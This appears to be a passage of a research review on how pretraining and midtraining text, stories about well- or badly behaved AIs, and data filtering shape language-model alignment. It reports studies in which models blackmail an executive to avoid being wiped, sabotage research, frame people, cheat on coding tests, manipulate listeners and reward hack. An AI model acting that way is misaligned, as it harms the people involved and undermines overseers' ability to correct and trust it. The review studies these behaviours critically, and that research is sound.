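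Training that conflicts with the documents is more of a threat to their effect. Baines and colleagues midtrained a model on 190 million tokens about the shipping charter, then fine-tuned it on examples that fitted both the charter and the pursuit of profit. The model followed the charter in 90% of cases where a cheaper choice would have broken it. When the researchers changed 2% of the fine-tuning examples to favour profit, the figure fell to 13%. Documents about well-behaved AIs did not reliably protect against emergent misalignment either. All four main versions trained by Tice and colleagues became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* and research at Anthropic have since examined the limits of such documents.

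### Personality tests and capability costs

If the added documents improved the model's character in general, its answers to questions unrelated to AI risk should improve too. Tice and colleagues tested this with about 8,000 questions about personality traits. In one, a user asks whether it is acceptable to destroy a rival's business in revenge, and the possible replies range from having a peaceful conversation to hacking the rival's systems.

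Before post-training, the model trained with documents about well-behaved AIs scored lower than the unfiltered model on psychopathy and on Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people. Scores on five broader traits, such as agreeableness and openness, hardly differed. Filtering raised scores for the negative traits, even though it had lowered the misalignment rate. Tice and colleagues think the filtered model had learned little about how an AI should behave and so answered closer to chance. Post-training removed most of these differences. The documents seem to have taught the model how AIs act in high-stakes situations more than they changed its general disposition.

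Other abilities declined only modestly. Across seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar skills, the average score after post-training was 49% for the unfiltered version, 48% for the filtered one, 47% for the one given documents about well-behaved AIs only late in training, and 45% for the one given them throughout. Some individual scores changed much more. On questions about everyday physical tasks, the version given these documents throughout training scored 55%, compared with 66% for the unfiltered version. A version that combined the same documents with filtering also scored 66% on those questions but did badly in arithmetic, with 24% against 35%. It is hard to see why filtering out text about AI would restore physical common sense and damage arithmetic. These differences may be due to chance variation between training runs, which could also have affected the misalignment rates.

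## Whether the influence of stories survives later training

Tice and colleagues tested models that had fairly light post-training, with no reinforcement learning. Commercial models go through much more post-training, including long reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming. People also use them to carry out tasks as well as to answer questions. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each tested whether documents about well-behaved AIs still affect larger models, and they got different results.

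### OpenAI's test with reasoning training

Tomek Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained the first on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs (about 340 million tokens) from the collection that Tice and colleagues had published, and the second on the same number of documents about badly behaved AIs. The third got no extra documents. All three then went through the same reasoning training, which ended with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. The researchers left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the effect of the documents.

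| Kind of test | Good documents compared with bad ones | Compared with no extra documents |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Better | Good documents better, bad ones worse |
| Seven chat tests | Similar on five, better on one, worse on one | Both kinds equal or better |
| Tasks carried out with tools | No significant difference on average | No significant difference on average |

The multiple-choice questions were the ones Tice and colleagues had used, and many described situations like those in the documents. The three versions ranked in the expected order, but they differed less than the models Tice and colleagues had trained, and all three chose the acceptable action more often.

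The chat tests were less like the documents. One continued real ChatGPT conversations that tend to draw deceptive replies. Another threatened the model with replacement to see if it would resort to blackmail. The version trained on good documents did better than the one trained on bad documents on the blackmail test, but worse on a benchmark of concern for human well-being. In the tasks with tools, the researchers looked for secret rule-breaking and set coding problems so hard that a program could pass only by cheating.

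Surprisingly, the bad documents often helped too. On every chat test, models trained on either kind of document did as well as or better than models trained on neither, with the largest gains on blackmail and well-being. Korbak and colleagues suggest that any text about alignment, however the AIs in it behave, makes the subject more salient to the model, and that this may help it learn good conduct from reinforcement learning. They say they have no good explanation for the cases where bad documents worked better than good ones. Chance could also be responsible, since each version was trained only once.

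On the tests that least resembled the documents, reasoning training had a larger effect than the documents did. Scores on all the chat tests except blackmail rose during reinforcement learning, although none of that training targeted safety.

Korbak and colleagues tried only one kind of document, and they think 340 million tokens may be too few or the documents may need to come earlier in training. They also warn that such documents could make a model better at recognising tests, which would raise its scores without improving its behaviour outside tests.

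### Blackmail and stories about good AIs

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report much better results at Anthropic. Their main test is a blackmail scenario that Anthropic had published a year earlier. The model has a goal, such as serving American interests, and access to a company's email. The emails show that an executive is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. The model can accept the decision, object openly, or threaten to reveal the affair. Other scenarios test whether a model sabotages cancer research or frames somebody for a crime.

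In the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude", though the rate was still quite high under the name Claude. Kutasov and colleagues infer that safety training had led the model to associate good conduct with the character called Claude, and that another name partly detached the model from that character.

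The researchers then tried to change how the model predicts AIs in general will behave. They had a pretrained model write openly fictional stories about an AI that behaves as described in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, then on ordinary chat transcripts to make it usable as an assistant. The resulting model misbehaved less in the test scenarios than a version trained without the stories, although the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations.

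For a larger experiment, the researchers wrote about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) in which an AI shows what they call good mental health. It sets boundaries, handles self-criticism and stays calm in difficult conversations, and the narration describes its thoughts and feelings. Many of the stories are about ordinary but trying conversations with users. The researchers added the stories to other documents about the constitution, such as invented blog posts and podcast transcripts. The mixture reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the other documents alone.

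With a large set of constitutional documents and an emphasis on positive stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Converted to a correlation in the same way as the results from Tice and colleagues, this drop gives an r of about 0.47, several times the usual media effect. But each data point is again a single trial of a model, and the figure combines the effect of the stories with that of the other documents.

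### Advice that worked with less text

Kutasov and colleagues found a more efficient method than stories. They also trained Claude Sonnet 4 on chat transcripts and averaged its misalignment rate across the blackmail, sabotage and framing scenarios.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resists temptations much like those in the test | 30 million | 15% |
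| The same, with more reasoning about ethics in the replies | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with a larger dataset | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice dataset needed about a twenty-eighth as much text, and it resembled the test much less. In the test, an AI with tools has to decide what to do, while in the advice transcripts a user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. In one transcript, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act more freely without human approval. Claude explains what the choice depends on and leaves the decision to the people responsible.

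The quality of the replies mattered a great deal. Before training, another copy of Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution more closely. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%. The researchers conclude that a model learns more from explanations of why an action is right than from examples of the action alone.

This could also explain why stories with inner monologue work, since a narrator can give a character's reasons. But it doesn't show that stories are the best way to give reasons. Kutasov and colleagues did not compare stories with advice of equal length and quality, and they are unsure which features of the stories matter. Any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked equally well.

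### Whether science fiction taught Claude to blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues attribute the blackmail to Claude 4's safety training, which consisted mostly of conversations and hardly covered tasks with tools. In such unfamiliar situations, they argue, the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, "most likely" from science fiction.

The evidence for the gap in safety training is good. Better safety examples reduced the misbehaviour, and so did adding descriptions of tools to conversations used in reinforcement learning, even though the model never needed the tools. The effect of the name and the success of the stories make it plausible that the model falls back on pretrained expectations. The post offers no direct evidence that these expectations come from science fiction, because no experiment removed science fiction and measured the effect.

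The fact that adding good stories reduces blackmail doesn't show that bad stories caused it. Good stories could counteract a tendency that came from AI safety research, from thrillers about human blackmailers, or from the way the model pursues a goal. In a typical transcript, the model writes that it can't serve American interests once Kyle has wiped it, and that the affair gives it leverage. A model could produce that argument without having been trained on text about rogue computers, although what a model writes before acting may not reveal what caused the action.

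Stories about people could be a source too. *Story Imprinting* cites a 2023 study by Roger Grosse and colleagues, who estimated which pretraining documents had most influenced particular answers from a model. For an answer in which an AI says it doesn't want to be shut down, one of the most influential documents was about a human struggling to survive in a desert, so filtering out stories about rebellious robots would not have removed it.

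The press was less cautious than Anthropic's researchers. Space Daily's *Claude tried to blackmail its testers in 96% of trials* (2026) states in its headline that the reason is "the science fiction the model read on the way up", though the article calls this the most plausible explanation. It also reports that Anthropic told journalists the source was internet text portraying AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, a broader category than science fiction.

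The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues comes closest to a direct test, but it removed much more than fiction and measured only multiple-choice answers. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to pretrain one model on ordinary text, a second on the same text with science fiction about AI replaced by other fiction, and a third with AI safety writing replaced by other research. They would then give all three identical post-training and test them in the blackmail scenario.

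### Why the two laboratories' results differ

The amount of text is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI used 340 million tokens, while Anthropic's first story experiment found an effect with 14 million. In Anthropic's experiments, blackmail kept falling as the collection of constitutional documents grew to 350 million tokens, but OpenAI used nearly as much text.

The documents differ more. OpenAI's describe many invented AIs that face a choice between an acceptable and an unacceptable action, and stay close to the multiple-choice questions. Anthropic's cover a whole character in many situations, and many are about Claude by name. Both collections give reasons for an AI's conduct, so the presence of reasons alone can't explain the difference.

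The later training also differed. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding, while Kutasov and colleagues used environments that target harmlessness to test whether the effect of their documents lasts. They compared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had trained on constitutional documents. All four improved during reinforcement learning, and the three trained on the documents kept their lead. This is encouraging, but training that rewards good conduct is unlikely to erase a tendency towards it. The test also didn't examine stories separately from the rest of the documents.

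Documents may work partly by changing what a model learns from later examples of good conduct. Chloe Li and colleagues proposed this in a 2026 paper on "model spec midtraining", in which a model trains on documents about its developer's specification before it trains on examples. *Story Imprinting* lists the paper among research on synthetic stories, but the documents discuss a specification and the reasons for it, so the paper is only indirect evidence about fiction. If Li and colleagues are right, documents should do less in a pipeline like OpenAI's, which has no safety examples. In Anthropic's first story experiment, stories helped a model that later trained only on generic chats, so such examples aren't strictly necessary, although that model had no reinforcement learning.

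The results also conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on good stories or documents with models trained on neither, mostly on blackmail and similar scenarios. On OpenAI's blackmail test, the model trained on good documents also did substantially better than the one trained on none, but so did a model trained on bad documents. Anthropic reports no such control, so some of the fall from 65% to 19% might come from training on a lot of text about AI and ethics, however the AIs in it behave. Training a model on 12,000 stories about treacherous AIs, or about kind humans, would show how much of the fall does.

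Google DeepMind's interpretability team had mixed success with a third model, Gemini 3 Flash. The team's June 2026 paper, *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, describes training the model on invented forum threads, emails and research papers about Gemini's good traits, and on chat examples that show those traits. The chat examples improved results on all four safety tests. The documents improved results on most of them, often adding to the gain from the chat examples.

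The team took weeks to get any benefit from the documents, and early attempts often damaged the model's other abilities. In many of the early documents, a character criticises Gemini and then suddenly realises that Gemini was right. The team thought this plot sent a muddled signal and told the writing model to avoid it. They didn't test this change separately, so it is hard to say how much it helped.

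### Reverting to pretrained behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a general reason why post-training might be fragile. They propose that a model behaves rather like a row of springs, one for each dataset it has trained on, and that larger datasets make stiffer springs. When a developer fine-tunes the model on a little new data, its fit to each older dataset gets worse in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset:

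|D₁| × Δ₁ ≈ |D₂| × Δ₂

Here |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the pretraining and post-training data, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are how far the model moves from the behaviour it learned from each. Olmo 3 was trained on about 132 times as many tokens in pretraining as in post-training, so by this rule a small disturbance would move it about 132 times as far from its post-training behaviour as from its pretrained behaviour.

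The derivation treats the model as a program that compresses all its training data together, so it leaves out the order of training. That is a serious simplification, because *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* found that the same text can have different effects early and late in training. Ji and colleagues also had to assume a particular statistical distribution for the data.

Their experiments test two predictions. The first is that a model should move back towards its pretrained behaviour more easily than away from it. They saved versions of several Llama models at three points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on answers from later ones and later versions on answers from earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers produced a lower prediction penalty in every comparison (0.159 against 0.202 in one case). However, a version with more fine-tuning may simply be better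 at fitting answers of this sort, whether they come from an earlier or a later version.

The other prediction is that more thoroughly trained models rebound faster. Ji and colleagues trained two small models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models with more safe examples began with better scores but lost them faster and ended up worse. The loss was also faster in larger models and those with more pretraining. But the new examples were unsafe, so the decline isn't purely a return to pretrained behaviour. A simple return would also leave all the models at about the same level, rather than leaving the most thoroughly trained ones with the worst scores.

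Kutasov and colleagues also write that a model "reverts" to pretraining, but they are describing how it behaves in an unfamiliar situation, with no further training. Ji and colleagues fine-tune their model in the opposite direction, so evidence for one kind of reversion isn't evidence for the other.

A few hundred million tokens of stories about good AIs are a small dataset next to trillions of tokens of ordinary text. If the spring account is roughly right, later training would therefore undo their influence almost as easily as it undoes the effects of post-training.

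### How easily later training overrides the documents

No outside group seems to have repeated Anthropic's story experiment since it appeared in May 2026, but several have tested similar documents. The most thorough test is by Baines and colleagues, who invented the shipping charter. They found that fine-tuning can largely cancel the effect of documents about AIs that follow the charter, even if only a small share of the fine-tuning examples favour profit.

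This took only 164 conflicting examples among 8,192. The reverse experiment used documents about profit-seeking AIs and the same number of examples favouring the charter, and profit-seeking fell less steeply, from 92% to 46%. The midtraining documents contained more than 2,000 times as many tokens as the conflicting examples, so dataset size can't be the only factor. The shift toward profit was larger, which fits the idea that pretraining still has some influence, since ordinary text presumably contains more buyers who choose the cheapest bid than clerks who follow an egalitarian charter.

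Reinforcement learning weakened the effect even without conflicting examples. In another model, Gemma 4, the documents raised charter-following by 34% after fine-tuning on examples but by only 8% after reinforcement learning on the same kind of task. The rewarded choices were equally consistent with following the charter and with pursuing profit, but the trained models mostly favored profit. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, and they think AI companies may have better methods than the published ones.

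Other researchers have tried to use documents to limit what a model learns from bad examples. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) invented a "quarantine" mode, marked by a new token. Their documents, 300 million tokens in total, describe AIs that may misbehave in this mode but behave well everywhere else. After training a 120-billion-parameter model on the documents, they trained it to give dangerous advice in quarantine mode and tested it outside that mode. It gave harmful advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the documents. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%.

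So the documents changed what the model learned from the same bad examples. But the method did not work reliably in versions with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters, and prompts that merely resembled the quarantine instructions brought back some of the bad behaviour. Simply telling the model during the bad training that it is an assistant that gives harmful advice worked at least as well. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried a similar approach with reward hacking, using about 56,000 documents that presented it as compatible with good conduct. A model that learned to reward hack still became misaligned more broadly.

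The effect of good examples also fades if later training rewards something else. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers first trained models on conversations that persuade by honest means, then rewarded them only for how far they changed a listener's beliefs. The models soon went back to manipulation, although some remained less manipulative than models that had not been trained on the honest conversations. The study used demonstrations rather than stories, but there is no obvious reason why the influence of stories would survive the same reward better.

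### Does choosing an option predict acting?

Psychologists who use the noise-blast task have to assume that how loud a blast someone chooses in a laboratory is related to their aggression elsewhere. Researchers who give a model two options and record its choice similarly assume that the choice is related to how the model behaves in other settings, and the evidence for this is mixed.

In OpenAI's experiment, good and bad documents had opposite effects on multiple-choice answers but no consistent effect on how the models acted with tools. A researcher who had run only the multiple-choice test would have reported a success, while one who had run only the chat test on well-being would have concluded that stories about bad AIs improve a model. Elson and colleagues found the same problem when they scored one set of noise blasts in several ways and got more aggression, less aggression or no effect,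 depending on the method. Korbak and colleagues avoided this problem by reporting all their tests.

A model's statements about its values are an even weaker guide. Baines and colleagues found that training on the 164 conflicting examples largely stopped one charter-trained model from following the charter, yet the models discussed and endorsed it in conversation about as often with that training as without it. After reinforcement learning, a model that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Google DeepMind's early models could list the traits from their documents before they reliably showed them in conversation. Kutasov and colleagues found that even Claude Opus 4.5 answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think, so a model may learn the constitution partly as facts about somebody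 else.

Watching a model act is better, but one kind of action doesn't show how the model will behave in others. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on invented records of tool use, and the model then leaked confidential information in about 24% of trials, up from 4.6%. Its blackmail rate stayed below 3%, so a safety report based on blackmail alone would have missed most of the change.

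Developers can also make a test less informative by training on scenarios like it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios much like the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In other kinds of situations, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios. Tice and colleagues generated documents from their own test questions, which raises a milder version of this concern.

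The blackmail scenario has a further weakness if Kutasov and colleagues are right that Claude treated it as the opening of a dramatic story. The test would then partly measure how the model continues such stories. Similarly, people in the noise-blast task know that a researcher has approved the harm. In both cases, the setting may permit behaviour that would not occur elsewhere. A model that can't tell a story from a real company's email is still dangerous, because it could behave the same way in a real crisis that resembles the start of a thriller.

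To find out how well choices predict actions, researchers could measure both in many separately trained models, using the same dilemmas. Detecting a correlation of 0.5 with 80% probability would take about 29 models. Anthropic made a similar comparison among its experimental models and found a high correlation between giving better answers to open questions about the constitution and blackmailing less. But these models differed mainly in the documents they had trained on, and all then received much the same light fine-tuning. In the shipping experiment, the documents were identical but the fine-tuning differed, and the models' statements no longer matched their choices.

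## Filtering violent, toxic and dangerous text

Besides adding documents about well-behaved AIs, developers remove text from training data, and they did so for years before anyone ran experiments on stories about robots. If research on violent media carries over to language models, a model trained on less violent text should behave less aggressively. The evidence suggests that filtering hostile text does make a base model less hostile, but it can also make the finished assistant harder to correct. Filtering works much better against dangerous knowledge than against hostility.

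### How filters choose what to remove

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. It takes little compute but is crude, because "kill" occurs in threats, in *Macbeth*, and in gardening advice. A classifier is usually a small model that has learned from labelled examples to give each document a score. The developer sets a threshold and removes every document on the wrong side of it.

A filter's threshold can greatly affect how much text remains in a dataset. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a filter that scores web pages for educational value. Lowering the minimum score from 3 to 2 increases the dataset from 1.3 trillion tokens to 5.4 trillion.

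A filter's recall is the share of harmful documents it removes, and its precision is the share of removed documents that are harmful. Suppose 10,000 of one million documents are harmful. A strict filter removes 90% of the harmful documents and 5% of the harmless ones, while a lenient filter removes 60% and 0.5%.

| Filter | Harmful, removed | Harmful, missed | Harmless, removed | Recall | Precision |
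|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9,000 | 1,000 | 49,500 | 90% | 15% |
| Lenient | 6,000 | 4,000 | 4,950 | 60% | 55% |

The strict filter correctly keeps 95% of harmless documents, but because harmful documents are rare, it still removes more than five harmless documents for every harmful one. Changing the threshold can reduce the number of harmless documents removed or the number of harmful ones kept, but only by increasing the other.

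Filtering out smaller pieces of text can preserve more of the knowledge a model should keep. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep models from learning medicine, a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge, without harming their knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, removing single tokens harmed knowledge of biology less than removing whole documents did, presumably because a page with one medical paragraph could stay in the data without that paragraph.

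Companies rarely publish details of their filtering. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists duplicates, personal data and "not safe for work" content among the material its developers filtered out, but does not list violence separately.

### Removing knowledge

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from learning facts related to biological weapons. They had a language model extract key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. For one model, they removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data and 9% of the midtraining data. For another, a classifier re-examined the flagged midtraining documents and cleared about half. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so the filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the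 training.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens, the same scale that Tice and colleagues later used. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option quiz about these facts, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. Filtering did not harm the models' general knowledge or common sense.

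The knowledge was also hard to restore. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of the missing biology, more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards could withstand. In Bandura's terms, a filter like this prevents reproduction, because the model lacks the knowledge needed to carry out the behavior, regardless of motivation.

But the protection has a large gap, because the filtered models could use a scientific abstract containing the answer when a prompt included one. A model with a search tool could therefore look up much of what it lacks. Fine-tuning combined with such abstracts defeated every defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested. Their questions also measure knowledge of facts, which is only part of what someone would need to build a weapon.

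Other results conflict on how durable this kind of ignorance is. Rathi and Radford found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow. An unfiltered model needed only 1/7,000 of the computing to predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, and 1/30 to match the document-filtered one. But in *DETER* (2026), the largest filtered model caught up with the unfiltered one at predicting medical papers after training on only 100,000 tokens of them, less than the length of a typical novel. This may be because a model can quickly learn the style and vocabulary of medical papers, which improves its predictions, while individual facts take longer. Both studies filtered medicine, which probably appears in far more ordinary text than weapons research does, so their results may not apply to the facts that O'Brien and colleagues removed.

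### Why toxic text can make toxicity easier to remove

Filtering out toxic text, such as insults and slurs, has produced weaker results. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because toxicity is a propensity (here called a disposition). A model needs particular documents to learn a laboratory technique, but it can put together an insult from words in thousands of ordinary texts. They call this explanation speculative.

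Longpre and colleagues had already found in 2023 that filtering toxic text out of the training data made their models produce less of it but also made them worse at recognising it. Filtering for quality made the models' output more toxic. That may be because quality filters favour polished writing such as books, which contained more coarse language than the other sources in the training data.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, studied what happens after developers try to correct a model trained on toxic text. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan posts ranged from 0% to 25%, and they trained each version twice. They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity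 away from the direction that represents toxicity while the model writes.

The table compares the version without 4chan to the version with 10%. Toxicity is an automatic rating, from 0 to 100, of the models' continuations of test prompts. The penalty is the usual prediction penalty on ordinary web text, so a higher number means the correction has damaged the model's general writing more.

| Correction | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Penalty, no 4chan | Penalty, 10% 4chan |
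|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The model trained on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained without it when neither was corrected, but less toxic under every correction in the table. Steering helped most when 4chan posts made up 10% of the training data, and helped less at higher shares.

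Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A network represents many concepts as directions in its internal activity, and when it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions have to overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

E_i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all other concepts j

Here v_i and v_j are the two concepts' directions, each with length 1. A concept's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. In a toy network that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, rare patterns became less entangled as the researchers added examples of them. By analogy, a model that has trained on very little toxic text might store toxicity in nearly the same direction as something harmless, such as slang. Pushing the model away from toxicity would then also make it worse at using slang.

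The evidence for this account is mixed. A simple readout of internal activity identified toxic text slightly more accurately in the model trained on 4chan, which fits the account. But the account also predicts that steering should do less collateral damage when toxicity is less entangled, and strong steering raised the 4chan model's penalty by 0.61, compared with 0.28 for the clean model.

It is fairer to compare models with about the same penalty. The 4chan model with medium steering (2.85) had a toxicity of 8.2, against 19.8 for the clean model with strong steering (2.88). But on a second set of prompts, the same two models scored 14.3 and 13.3, so the 4chan model's advantage disappeared. The results with weak steering are better evidence for that advantage, because the penalty was equally small for both models and the 4chan model was less toxic on both sets of prompts.

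The 4chan model also seemed harder to trick into giving harmful answers. With strong steering, attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the clean model. The test used only 200 attack prompts, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

The results are at least a good reason not to judge a filter by the base model alone.

### Labelling and rewriting harmful text

A developer can also keep harmful text and label it. In 2023, Tomek Korbak and colleagues trained small models (around 100 million parameters) on text paired with scores for how well it matched human preferences. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models produced less toxic text than models that were only fine-tuned afterwards.

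This method succeeded where the labels on the Ed Sheeran documents failed, probably because a developer can ask for high-quality text every time the model writes, whereas users don't repeat a fiction label in their questions.

Maini and colleagues combined labels with rewriting. They scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5, then had a language model rewrite moderately harmful pages to explain the context. For example, a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. They turned the worst pages into dialogues in which one speaker refuses a harmful request, then turned such dialogues into moral lessons. They also inserted a warning tag throughout harmful pages. When the trained model writes, a search procedure drops the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

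The table shows how often models with 1.7 billion parameters complied with harmful requests. Each row from the third onwards adds something to the row above.

| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web pages | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten harmful ones | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags added, with the search procedure | 8.4% |

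Filtering alone made the model slightly worse. Maini and colleagues think that a model never trained on harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The improvement from refusal dialogues is less surprising, because they closely resemble the test.

All these rates come from models that were fine-tuned on school mathematics after safety training. Before that fine-tuning, the main versions all refused nearly every harmful request. So the table mostly shows how well refusals persist through unrelated training, and a developer who tested the models before the mathematics would have seen almost no difference between them.

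A larger experiment from 2026 also favours commentary over removal. One of the 3-billion-parameter models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* was prevented from learning from documents that a classifier rated as harmful, which made up 5.5% of the tokens. Models trained on both those documents and first-person comments about them better resisted attempts to trick them into helping with harmful requests. In moral dilemmas, the filtered model had much the same priorities as the ordinary one, with learning and creativity at the top, while models trained on the comments from the start put truthfulness and justice first. This makes sense, because a filter removes bad examples without providing good ones. Tice and colleagues suggest combining the methods by adding text about good AIs, putting discussions of misalignment in context, and filtering out only especially harmful examples.

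### "Brain rot" from social media posts

The experiment closest to a classic study of media exposure used Twitter posts. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued training four models on either junk or control posts, about 1.2 million tokens of each. In the main comparison, junk posts were short and had more than 500 likes, replies and shares, while control posts were long and had none. All the models then had a short round of instruction training.

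On a set of difficult science questions, Llama 3 8B scored 77% before the experiment, 72% after the control posts and 57% after the junk. After the junk, it often answered without reasoning first. Its risk score for following harmful instructions, out of 100, rose from 61 to 68 after the control posts and to 89 after the junk.

The researchers also gave the models a personality test in which they choose between responses to everyday situations. The best-known result, a rise in psychopathy, depends heavily on the model.

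| Model | Psychopathy before | After control posts | After junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 9.5 | 4.4 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.5 | 0.8 | 2.1 |

All four models scored higher on psychopathy after training on junk than after training on the control posts, but for two of them the difference was about one point. Qwen3 scored far lower after training on either kind of post than it had before. Llama's score rose by 37.5 points after training on the control posts, and was another 36 points higher after junk. The control posts were long, unpopular tweets, so the extra training more likely disrupted how Llama answers questions of this kind than made it nearly psychopathic.

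The scores also don't rise steadily with exposure. As the share of junk in Llama's training went from 0% to 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%, its psychopathy score went from 39.7 to 39.3, 29.4, 74.1 and 75.7. Xing and colleagues defend the test on the grounds that the model chooses what to do in concrete situations instead of describing itself, but its answers to test questions are still weak evidence of how it acts.

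The junk posts were angrier and more insulting than the control posts on average, but they were also shorter and more popular, so the experiment can't show whether hostile text makes models hostile. When the researchers defined junk by sensational content instead, Llama still scored higher on psychopathy than after training on control posts, but it became more agreeable and less narcissistic.

### What filters remove by accident

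Filters can remove a lot of fiction even when they aren't designed to. *Dolma* (2024) describes a common quality score that ranks web pages by how closely they resemble Wikipedia and puts about half of them in the lowest group. Roland and So's experiment showed that Wikipedia has hardly any dialogue or inner life, so this kind of score probably ranks stories low. Some developers exclude fiction deliberately. *1.5-Pints Technical Report* (2024) describes a small model whose developers took only non-fiction from Project Gutenberg, although they kept novels from another collection of books.

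De la Rosa and colleagues found that extra novels made a model's writing more varied, so losing fiction may make it duller. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) describes stories by GPT-4o-mini in which communities stand together and rarely attack anyone. It suggests that this happened because filters removed violent pages from the training data, but that is a guess, and post-training could have had the same effect.

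Filters also make more mistakes on some groups' writing than on others'. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) cites research in which African American English was more likely than other English to be mislabeled as hate speech. If a filter wrongly removes 10% of harmless posts in one dialect and 5% in another, the model has less chance to learn how speakers of the first dialect write. A stricter threshold may widen the gap between the two error rates.

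Removing text can also reduce a model's general ability. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared unfiltered web pages with five filtered versions of the same pages. Small models learned more from filtered text. But when models were large enough and went through the data enough times, those trained on the unfiltered pages made the best predictions. Large models even benefited from extra pages with the words in random order. The experiments used small samples of the web, and Mohri and colleagues estimate that the result would hold for a full web collection only with about 10³⁰ computing operations, far more than any known training run has used. They tested language and quality filters and measured prediction and benchmark scores, so their work doesn't show whether unfiltered text makes models more harmful.

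### Would a model without violent fiction be less aggressive?

No study seems to have removed violent fiction from a model's training data and then measured how aggressive or harmful the model became. *SEDATE* (2026) addresses a similar subject, but it measures a signal for aggression inside six trained models and suppresses it while they generate text, without changing their training data.

The experiments on toxic text are therefore the best available evidence, and they only partly support the General Aggression Model, which predicts that less exposure leads to less aggression. This held for the base models that Li and colleagues trained, which became more toxic as the share of 4chan posts rose to 20%. It failed once the researchers corrected the models, because those exposed to more toxic text were easier to correct. The theory gives no reason to expect this in people. The exposed models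 also became better at recognising toxic text, which is nearly the opposite of desensitisation.

Even the result for base models may not show aggression as Anderson and Bushman define it. Their definition requires an intention to harm, and those models may only have continued hostile prompts with more hostile text.

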